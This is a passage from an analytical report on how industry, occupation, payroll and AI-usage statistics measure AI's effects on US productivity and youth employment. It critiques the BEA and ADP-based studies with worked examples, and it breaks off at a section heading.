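Highfill and Samuels, both BEA economists, used a production account that BEA builds with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each industry, the account splits growth in output into contributions from labour, capital and purchased inputs. An input's contribution is its growth multiplied by its share of output, so if pay is 40% of output and hours rise by 5%, labour contributes 2 percentage points. The remaining growth is total factor productivity, which the Bureau used to call multifactor productivity.

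The account covers 61 private industries, but Census Bureau surveys give consistent figures on AI use for only 19 broader sectors, so each industry is assigned its sector's rate. Highfill and Samuels ranked the sectors by AI use in 2022 and called the top quarter AI-intensive. These five sectors are information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, management of companies, and education. They contain 11 of the 61 industries, and the other 50 are the comparison group.

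The regression is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(Dₛ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is an outcome, such as productivity growth, for industry i in year t. The term αᵢ captures whatever is permanently different about the industry, and γₜ captures whatever happened to all industries that year. Dₛ is 1 if the industry's sector s is AI-intensive and 0 if not. Postₜ is 1 in 2022 and 2023 and 0 in earlier years, back to 1998. The last term, εᵢₜ, is the unexplained remainder.

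The coefficient β measures how much more an outcome changed after 2021 in AI-intensive industries than in other industries. It does not measure how much productivity an industry gains from each extra firm that adopts AI. β captures AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

The economists estimated β by predicting what the AI-intensive industries would have done in 2022 and 2023 and comparing the prediction with what happened. Here, subtracting averages gives the same result. Total factor productivity growth rose from 0.75% to 2.01% a year in AI-intensive industries, a gain of 1.26 percentage points, and fell from 0.47% to −0.41% in the others, a loss of 0.88 points. The difference between the two changes is 2.1 points, the published estimate.

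### Where the gap came from

The table shows the main results. Labour and purchased inputs are in points of output growth, and the other rows are annual growth rates.

| | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, to 2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.1 |
| Labour productivity | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | +1.3 |
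| Output | 4.03 | 5.29 | 1.00 | 2.97 | −0.7 |
| Labour's contribution | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.8 |
| All purchased inputs | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.6 |
| Purchased services | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 1.98 | −1.1 |

The estimate for total factor productivity is significant at the 1% level, and the one for labour productivity only at the 10% level. The estimate for output is not significant.

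Highfill and Samuels conclude that AI appears to raise productivity and save on inputs, including labour. The saving is relative to other industries. AI-intensive industries added labour slightly faster after 2021 than before, and also bought more services. The estimates for these inputs are negative because the other 50 industries increased both much more. The pattern is stronger for labour productivity, whose growth barely changed in AI-intensive industries. About 94% of that estimate comes from a sharp fall in growth in the other industries.

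The comparison industries could have changed for reasons other than AI. Many were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and a restaurant that reopens its dining room hires staff and buys food whether or not publishers use AI. Manufacturing accounts for 19 of the 50 industries. According to BEA (2026), which has since extended the production account to 2024, manufacturing's contribution to the economy's total factor productivity growth fell from 0.25 points a year before 2021 to −0.05 points afterwards. The regression attributes this slowdown to the difference in AI use, whatever its cause.

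The result for young workers has a similar weakness. After 2021 the number of workers aged 25 to 44 fell relative to the number under 25 by about 1.8% a year in both groups of industries. The estimate shows a shift towards the young in AI-intensive industries because the ratio of older to younger workers had previously been rising there, by 1.9% a year. So the age mix in AI-intensive industries began to change at the same rate as in the others, which is a weaker finding than a growing preference for young staff. Hourly pay for under-25s in AI-intensive industries also fell relative to pay for those aged 25 to 44, compared with the other industries. Studies that follow young workers by occupation measure something different, since an industry can hire more young people while cutting the jobs that AI can do.

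Highfill and Samuels tested 38 outcomes. They were puzzled to find that AI-intensive industries relied relatively less on computer hardware, although AI needs a great deal of it. Part of the reason may be that AI companies' customers mostly use hardware in someone else's data centre.

Using the same design, Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, estimated that output prices in AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 points a year more slowly than they otherwise would have. Price growth rose in both groups, from 1.2% to 2.3% a year in AI-intensive industries and from 2.2% to 5.6% in the others. The others include farms, oil producers and refineries, so the jump in energy and food prices in 2022 may explain part of the difference. The price result is also not independent support for the productivity result, because statisticians use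 the same prices to calculate real output, so an industry whose prices rise more slowly also shows higher productivity growth. Labour's share of output in AI-intensive industries fell by 1.1 points a year relative to other industries, the kind of change that Coyle and Poquiz want statisticians to watch.

### A different list of early users

Highfill and Samuels repeated the analysis using the sectors in the top quarter for AI use in 2018. Four of the five sectors are the same. Finance and insurance replaces education, which raises the number of AI-intensive industries from 11 to 14.

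| Estimate of β | Top users in 2022 | Top users in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | +2.1 (significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Labour productivity | +1.3 (weakly significant) | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Labour's contribution | −0.8 (significant) | −0.9 (significant) |
| All purchased inputs | −1.6 (significant) | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Workers aged 25–44 relative to under-25s | −2.2 (significant) | −1.1 (not significant) |

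The second version does not refute the first, because its margin of error for total factor productivity runs from about −1.2 to +3.0 points, which includes the original 2.1. But the choice between the lists matters, because finance is now a heavy user of AI. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. The main version of the study therefore includes one of the heaviest-using sectors in the group meant to represent light use.

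Only the labour result holds when the list changes. The recovery in hiring elsewhere could affect this result more than the others, so the fact that it holds is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

### What counts as using AI

The ranking of sectors is based on surveys that asked different questions in different years. The first three rows below come from the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, and the last comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. Highfill and Samuels counted a firm as an AI user even if it had only tested AI.

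| Period | What the survey asked about | Used AI | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Use over three years | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 2021 | Amount of use in one year | 4.8% | Not an option |
| 2020–2022 | Use over three years | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| 2023 | Use in the past two weeks | 4.4% | 14.4% |

The apparent fall in 2023 probably reflects the switch to a question about use over two weeks. The 2022 figure, which is used to classify sectors as AI-intensive, is the least certain. Highfill and Samuels treated "don't know" answers as "no". The rate would have been 6.9% if they had left those firms out, and 29.8% if all of those firms had been using AI. A sector where many managers answered "don't know" could therefore have been misclassified.

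Census Bureau researchers Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that their studies of the annual survey exclude "don't know" answers, while their studies of the two-weekly survey count firms that gave them as not using AI. The published rates from the two surveys would therefore differ even if the questions were the same.

The wording of the two-weekly survey has also changed twice. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so an insurer that used a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could fairly answer no. When the bureau began asking about use in any business function, measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence"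 with "Super Intelligence" and added a note giving the old name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the two-weekly figures from November 2025.

| Period | Question | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI, in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI, in producing goods or services | About 10% |
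| 3–16 November 2025 | AI, in any business function | 17.3% |
| 15–28 June 2026 | AI, in any business function | 21.7% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | AI, in any business function | 24.6% |
| 5–18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence", in any business function | 24.2% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", in any business function | 25.0% |

Changing the question from "producing goods or services" to "any business function" affected the figures far more than the new name, which so far seems to have had little effect. If the figures are joined into one series, AI use appears to almost double in late 2025 because of the new question, so comparing sectors within one period is safer. In November 2023, use was 13.8% in the information sector and 3.8% overall, according to the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). By May 2026, it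 was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

These are shares of firms, so a two-person bookshop counts as much as a national chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers. Weighting firms by employment can change which sectors look AI-intensive. Dinlersoz and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of manufacturers used AI in 2016–2018, but those firms employed about 20% of the sector's workers. Highfill and Samuels put all of manufacturing in the comparison group.

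The two-weekly survey also excludes firms that operate in several sectors from its sector rates, although it counts them in the national rate. These firms include many of the large companies that use AI most. For example, a retailer with its own warehouses and data centre would be missing from the rates for retail, warehousing and information.

### Two years of data and one label per sector

The AI-intensive group has only 22 observations after 2021, from 11 industries over two years. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so that year was almost over before generative AI reached most firms. Highfill and Samuels chose 2022 as the starting year because Google searches for AI took off then, and they left other starting years for later research. Rerunning the regression with a false starting year, such as 2016, would show whether gaps of 2 points also appear without AI.

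The estimate's size is another reason to doubt it. In 2016–2018, AI users in the information sector employed about 30% of its workers. If they accounted for a similar share of output in 2022, their productivity would have had to grow about 7 percentage points a year faster to raise the sector's productivity growth by 2.1 points. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *AI Survey Appendix*, American finance chiefs credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of only 1.8% in 2025, when the tools were much better.

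BEA's extended account offers some support for the study. Nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster total factor productivity growth than the whole economy between 2021 and 2024. However, BEA did not rerun the regression and does not claim that AI caused the growth. It also warns that the productivity figure for real estate, one of the 11, may reflect a mismatch in how statisticians price owner-occupied homes. Real estate counts as much as any other industry in the regression because Highfill and Samuels weighted all 61 equally.

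Some of the AI-intensive industries also sell AI. The information sector includes software publishers and cloud companies, whose output grows when other firms buy AI, even if they don't use it themselves. For this reason, the economist Kevin Stiroh separated makers of information technology from its users in a well-known 2002 study of the computer boom. Highfill and Samuels could not separate them, because companies that develop AI usually sell other things under the same industry code. They assumed that the effect of using AI outweighs the effect of producing it. Chip makers are in the comparison group, as part of manufacturing, so the AI boom may have raised output in both groups.

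Using a single rate for each sector also groups unlike industries together. Law firms get the same rate as computer systems designers, and film studios get the same rate as telephone companies. If all the AI use in professional services were in systems design, the regression would still attribute any change in law firms' productivity to AI.

### How outsourcing could produce the same result

Suppose a publishing industry, which is AI-intensive, and a business support industry, which is not, each have output of $100 million. Publishing has 400 staff and business support has 600, and everyone earns $100,000. Publishing spends $20 million on services. Neither industry is growing. In the year that publishers adopt AI, they also move 40 clerks to business support contractors, who charge $4 million, the same as the clerks' pay. The AI has no effect on anyone's work.

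The table uses each industry's starting shares of output. The last column is what the regression would report.

| | Publishing | Business support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0% | 4% | −4 points |
| Labour's contribution | −4 points | +4 points | −8 points |
| Contribution of purchased services | +4 points | 0 | +4 points |
| Total factor productivity growth | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Growth in output per worker | 11.1% | −2.5% | +13.6 points |

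The regression would show AI saving labour and making workers more productive, although the same clerks are doing the same work. Total factor productivity is unaffected by this error, because the account records the services that replaced the clerks. But if BEA allocated only $2 million of the $4 million purchase to publishers, their total factor productivity would appear to grow by 2%.

Few industries outsource a tenth of their staff in one year, but a much smaller shift could account for the published estimate, a 0.8-point fall in labour's contribution. Labour's share of output in AI-intensive industries is about 35%, so moving a little over 2% of staff a year to contractors would have been enough to cause that fall. BEA lists outsourcing, investment and greater efficiency as possible reasons why labour's contribution falls in a growing industry.

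The study's own results are evidence against outsourcing as the explanation. Outsourcing should raise purchases of services in AI-intensive industries relative to the others, but the study estimates a relative fall of 1.1 points. Outsourcing would fit only if the tables had missed a large share of the purchases, or if something else had cut purchases by more than outsourcing raised them. A general recovery in the comparison industries, which added both staff and services, fits the figures better.

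A change of industry code has a different effect. Suppose a state agency moves a publishing site with 100 staff and output of $10 million to business support because it now mainly handles orders for other companies. Publishing is left with 300 staff and output of $90 million, so its output per worker rises from $250,000 to $300,000. In the regression, this rise looks the same as a productivity gain. If AI changed the site's work, recoding will tend to coincide with adoption, and controlling for the year would not remove the effect.

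### Do firms know how much AI they will use?

The two-weekly survey also asks whether businesses expect to use AI in the next six months. In September 2023, 3.7% were using it and 6.3% expected to, but by February 2024 only 5.4% were using it. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 BEA working paper, Highfill and Samuels compared such forecasts with actual use over 2023–2026 and found a learning curve. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations.

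BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that businesses' forecasts of AI use came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. An error of 2 points is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but it was half the total in 2023, when about 4% did. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the paper's latest comparison shows that just over 20% of businesses in the last quarter of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% used it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and in professional services had expected less growth than they reported.

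Later figures suggest that firms are again underestimating their future AI use. According to the Census Bureau, the share expecting to use AI within six months stayed between 20% and 23% from December 2025 to May 2026. Actual use in early October, six months after the April surveys, was 24.6%. The change may be temporary. Expected and actual totals can also be similar even when many firms predicted wrongly, because firms that dropped their plans offset firms that adopted AI unexpectedly.

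The July paper also compared early users' reasons for adopting AI with what later happened in their industries. Firms had told the Census Bureau why they used AI in 2016–2018. Where many firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity grew relatively faster. Where many wanted to automate tasks done by workers, industries used more capital and bought fewer services, but labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly. If AI caused the labour saving in the February study, the saving should have been clearest in these industries. However, the reasons date from before generative AI, and the economists attribute some of the unclear results to coarse data.

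### What other tests find

Studies of individual workplaces do not show an immediate jump in productivity. Dinlersoz and colleagues describe research on American factories in which productivity fell after a plant adopted AI and rose only later, with the largest drops at older plants. Another study of the 2016–2018 adopters found that AI users were more productive, but not by a statistically significant margin. If firms in 2022 had the same early drop, the industry figures should have shown a loss.

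Firms report little effect on jobs. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, as Tabarrok notes. Information was the only sector where fewer than 92% reported no change. These percentages count firms rather than workers, so the few that reported a change could include some very large employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that job cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more business functions. After accounting for that, whether staff used AI in their own tasks made no significant difference.

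European evidence comes from a survey of firms that does not compare industries. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher rate than the Census Bureau's, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. This three-year productivity forecast is smaller than the gain Highfill and Samuels estimated for a single year.

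*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, combined a Gallup survey of how often workers use AI with output and employment by state and industry for 2016–2024. The economists could then compare the same industry in different states, such as finance in Ohio and finance in Texas, so a national slump in manufacturing could not affect the result. Output grew faster after 2020 where more workers reported frequent use. Employment was also higher, but the estimate was imprecise. The output pattern did not appear when the economists instead used the Census Bureau's rates of AI use by industry.

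The workers' answers date from 2025 and early 2026, after the growth they are meant to explain. Fast-growing businesses may have had more money and more reason to buy AI. Comparing states also doesn't solve the recoding problem. State agencies assign the industry codes, so a batch of code changes in one state would look like a local boom or slump.

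## What do occupation, payroll and task data show that industry totals miss?

Occupation data are less affected by recoding and outsourcing than industry data, because a clerk who moves to a contractor is still counted as a clerk. Payroll records add details that industry totals lack, such as each worker's age and hiring month. The best-known study to combine the two found no widespread job loss, but young Americans' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen far behind their employment in other jobs.

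### A 19% gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. They limited the sample to full-time staff under 70 at firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left 3.5 million to 5 million workers a month. ADP's researchers had already sorted more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations.

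The economists then gave each occupation an AI exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. The score is based on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to estimate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if a language model could do this alone, and half if it would also need extra software. If an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 8 count fully and 6 count half, its score is (8 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.55. The economists ranked occupations by score and split them into fifths. Cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed fifth, and software developers are in the most exposed.

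| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Everyone in the sample | About +6% |

The headline figure of 19% comes from the first two rows. If young workers' employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with their employment elsewhere, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% below 110.

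Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the fall in exposed ones. The 19% gap is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap also counts people who switch from exposed to other jobs twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and then 10 switch from exposed jobs to other jobs. The exposed group, now 90, is 18% smaller than the other group, now 110, although everyone still has a job.

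The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed, whereas widespread layoffs would have raised departures. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and pay in shares.

### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

The 19% is a raw comparison, so it could partly reflect which firms employ young people in exposed jobs. If software companies cut junior programmers because of interest rates, the gap would widen even if AI played no part. Leaving out technology firms, which the economists identified by their NAICS codes, made little difference. They also estimated a model that compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month. A firm that cuts every kind of job by a tenth doesn't affect this estimate, but one that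 cuts only junior programmers does.

The results are smaller and less stable than the headline figure. The table shows them for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, which are close to percentages for values this small.

| Data and rules for including firms | Most exposed fifth | Next fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, strict rules | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| June 2026 data, same strict rules | −5.3 (not significant) | −12.8 |
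| June 2026 data, looser rules | −6.8 | −11.3 |

Between the first two rows, the economists improved how they match ADP's occupations to exposure scores and filled in missing job titles. The estimate for the most exposed fifth halved, while the estimate for the next fifth hardly changed. If AI were the cause, the most exposed jobs should show the largest loss, but in the newer data they don't. The scores may be too rough to rank neighbouring groups.

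Accounting for education weakens the result further. Many exposed jobs need a degree, and young graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range, because AI may be best at the knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

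Timing is another difficulty. By mid-2020, early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. This relative measure has since fallen about 30 points, 13 of which only reversed the earlier rise. It was back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal would not explain. Even so, Frank and colleagues, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), found that these jobs began deteriorating too early for ChatGPT to have started the decline.

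Lambert and Schindler offer a rival explanation in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), arguing that remote work discourages firms from hiring beginners. People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home. In Lambert and Schindler's data, from online professional profiles and job advertisements, accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same test on ADP records, the link with AI exposure survived and the link with remote work shrank. The two teams also defined junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Neither result settles which explanation is right.

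### Why industry figures pointed the other way

Highfill and Samuels found that under-25s gained ground on workers aged 25 to 44 in AI-intensive industries, the opposite of the payroll result. One reason for the difference is that their figures stop in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, while the payroll gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% by June 2026. They also measured change against each industry's trend since 1998, whereas the payroll comparison starts from November 2022.

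Grouping by industry can also, by itself, reverse the sign of the result. In this invented economy, the information sector is AI-intensive and retail is not. Both employ young people in office jobs, which are exposed to AI, and in other jobs, which are not. The number of older workers stays the same.

| Young workers | Information | Retail | Both sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 60 → 54 | 100 → 82 | 160 → 136 (−15%) |
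| Other jobs | 40 → 50 | 100 → 104 | 140 → 154 (+10%) |
| All jobs | 100 → 104 (+4%) | 200 → 186 (−7%) | 300 → 290 (−3%) |

The first two rows show that young workers lost jobs exposed to AI and gained others. The sector totals show that young workers did better in the sector that uses more AI, because most of the exposed jobs were in the other sector.

The two studies also differ in the workers they cover. BEA's figures cover every worker under 25, including teenagers, at all private employers. The payroll sample covers only full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that stayed with ADP throughout. A young person hired by a new company is therefore counted only in BEA's figures.

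Industry data can show the same direction of change as the payroll study if the categories are narrow enough and the period is longer. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, grouped matched employer-employee records by state and detailed industry. In the most exposed fifth of these cells, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appeared across most sectors. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and also found some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. The conflict therefore seems to come more from coarse sectors and a short period than from the use of industry codes, although new codes can still distort the data for cells this small.

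### Hiring in France and Canada

In October 2026 France's central bank, the Banque de France, published *Generative AI*, a study of the French labour market by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI could do or assist. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

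The French economists also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. If a firm of 100 people replaces everyone who leaves, and departures fall from 20 one year to 12 the next, its headcount is still 100 but its hiring has fallen by 40%. An industry table would show no change, even though graduates looking for a first job would find fewer openings. Hiring can fall in this way with or without AI. As in the United States, the French jobs that are easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

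Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. This need not conflict with the French study, which measures whether hiring fell more in jobs exposed to AI. Other causes could explain most of a general decline even if hiring fell somewhat more in those jobs.

American household surveys give mixed results as well. The main one, the Current Population Survey, covers more than 65,000 households a month. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* notes that some studies using it found little difference by AI exposure, while others linked exposure to lower employment and higher unemployment. Goldschlag considers the survey unsuitable for studying small groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25 because it reaches too few of them. The Economic Policy Institute's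 *Class of 2026* argues that AI is not the main cause of rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. That is a good reason to suspect a general slowdown, but it cannot show whether exposed jobs did worse during it.

### How five sources became four exposure categories

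Researchers have produced many AI exposure scores that measure different things. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five of them to help people choose careers, as its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains.

Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities people need at work. Eloundou and colleagues, and later Eisfeldt and colleagues, estimated which tasks a language model could do in half the time. Anthropic and Microsoft measured what people actually ask their AI models, Claude and Copilot, to do. The bureau combined these in four steps:

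1. Rank all occupations within each source from 0 to 1, so that different scales become comparable.
2. Estimate missing ranks from the other sources and the broad occupational group. This applied to 211 of 4,155 ranks, affecting 75 of 831 occupations.
3. Take the median of the three theoretical ranks, and separately the median of the two usage ranks.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

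The table applies the third step to an invented occupation.

| Source | Rank | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.70 | |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.90 | Theoretical: 0.85 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | 0.85 | |
| Anthropic | 0.95 | Usage: 0.80 |
| Microsoft | 0.65 | |

The medians limit the influence of any one unusual theoretical score. Keeping the theoretical and usage measures separate until the last step helps identify occupations that rank high on theory but low on usage, where AI could help but people rarely use it.

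Because every step uses ranks, the categories cannot show that AI has improved. If models became twice as useful for every occupation, each one would keep its category. The theoretical scores are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and models can now do far more. The bureau warns that a high category is not a forecast of job losses and does not distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. The sources also treat tasks as independent. If AI can do nine of a pharmacist's ten tasks but the law requires a person for the tenth, the pharmacist is still needed.

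### What AI developers can see

Usage data can help separate replacement from assistance. The Anthropic Economic Index matches several million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, and Claude sorts them by how people used it. A request to write a letter counts as "automative", while a request to check a draft counts as "augmentative".

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these measures with the change in each occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026. They included overall usage in the regression so that occupations with high usage would not dominate the result.

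| Age | One standard deviation more automation | One standard deviation more assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while workers in their forties gained slightly in those where people mostly use it for help. With usage data from September 2025 to April 2026, the figure for the youngest group is −8.4%. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI itself matters, because remote work and interest rates would not obviously produce it. But it is a correlation, and people may hand over more tasks in occupations that were already routine and shrinking.

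The index also cannot identify who is using Claude, so a student who asks for help with accounting homework adds to the usage for accountants. Because the conversations carry no employer or industry code, they can show that people use AI for a clerk's tasks but not whether those people work for an insurer or its contractor. Claude's users may also differ from those of other AI products, and the BLS warns that usage data may lean towards early adopters.

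State figures come somewhat closer to linking AI use with jobs. In the states with the heaviest Claude use relative to their workforce, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lightest use. Heavy-use states may also have more technology firms, so a slump in technology hiring would tend to produce the same pattern.

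### Payroll clients are not a random sample

ADP's clients are larger than typical employers, and the sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops, restaurants and hotels. It also includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, so it leaves out new firms and those that failed. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in the official payroll figures. When the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, ADP employment fell by 3.7%, which mainly reflects how much a changing client list can affect the total. The gap between young workers who were more and less exposed to AI was similar either way.

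A comparison with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey is more worrying. The table shows the difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, in percentage points. Positive values mean employment grew faster in the most exposed fifth.

| Sector | Official survey | ADP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 |
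| Goods production | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| All sectors | −1.9 | −13.2 |

The official gap for all sectors is one-seventh the size of ADP's and is not statistically different from zero. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. Without survey weights, the official gap widens to −4.2 points, still far from ADP's.

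The figures from the ADP sample and the official survey nearly match in professional services, information and finance, but those sectors employ 34% of young workers in the ADP sample and only 21.5% in the survey. The 19% is therefore credible for white-collar industries but probably too high for the whole economy, which makes an industry breakdown a useful check on the payroll data.

### Titles, use and contractors

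Job titles can stay the same when the work changes, and so can the exposure scores attached to them. About 30% of ADP's records have no title at all, and the economists filled many of these gaps with the same worker's earlier or later occupation. This assumes that the worker's job did not change in the meantime, but such changes are what a study of AI needs to measure. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with the gaps filled this way and by 8% without. Copying titles backwards can add workers to earlier months but not to the last month, which would make growth look weaker in every group. This should distort comparisons between groups less than the change in any one group.

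Exposure scores are an even weaker guide to whether people use AI. In a Statistics Canada survey, 35.9% of workers had used generative AI in their job in the year to March 2026 (Liang, 2026, *How AI is changing the workplace*). The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in accommodation and food. But a quarter of users applied it to almost none of their tasks, and 56% of non-users said it did not apply to their jobs (Friesen, 2026, *StatCan's first AI workforce survey*). Two accountants with the same exposure score may therefore work quite differently. The ADP data cannot distinguish them, because ADP hides its clients' names, so researchers can't match firms to records of AI adoption.

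In payroll data, outsourcing can look like AI replacing workers. Suppose an insurer that uses ADP for payroll moves 20 young clerks to a contractor that does not. The number of clerks across all employers stays the same, but the ADP sample loses 20 AI-exposed jobs. If the contractor also uses ADP, the clerks stay in the sample, but a comparison within the insurer still shows a loss of exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, which suggests that outsourcing is not the whole explanation. They still list movement to firms outside the sample as a particular concern.

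The table sets out how each kind of data responds to the same events. It assumes that the payroll sample includes the original employer.

| Event | Industry job totals | Occupation totals, all employers | Payroll sample | AI usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A workplace gets a new industry code | Jobs appear to move | No change | Usually no change | No change |
| Clerks move to a domestic contractor | Jobs change sector | No change | Jobs vanish if the contractor is not a client | No change |
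| Clerks' work moves to a foreign contractor | Jobs fall | Jobs fall | Jobs fall | No change |
| AI does half of a clerk's tasks, and the clerk stays | No change | No change | No change | Use rises |
| Fewer people leave, and firms hire fewer beginners | No change | No change | Fewer young workers | No change |
| A client replaces a self-employed freelancer with AI | No change | No change | No change | Use rises |

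Work that moves abroad, as call-centre work has, looks like automation in all three job counts. The usage column counts only use of products from the developer whose data the researcher has, so if the freelancer's client uses ChatGPT, Anthropic's index does not change.

The payroll entry for a new industry code is "usually" because ADP's researchers use an employer's industry, among other clues, to assign occupations to job titles. If a translation agency becomes a software publisher, its "language specialists" could move from translators to a software occupation while doing the same work. Similarly, an insurer that renames its customer service representatives "AI support specialists" could move them into a different occupation, and perhaps a different exposure group, without changing what they do.

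## Which statistics suit which purpose, and what would have to change?

Every source of job data misses some of the ways AI can change work, so the right statistics depend on the question. An official who wants to know next month whether clerks are losing their jobs needs a different series from an economist who wants to know in three years whether AI was the cause. Some of the gaps come from how agencies collect data and would be fairly cheap to close, but others are inherent in classifying businesses by industry.

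### The main American series

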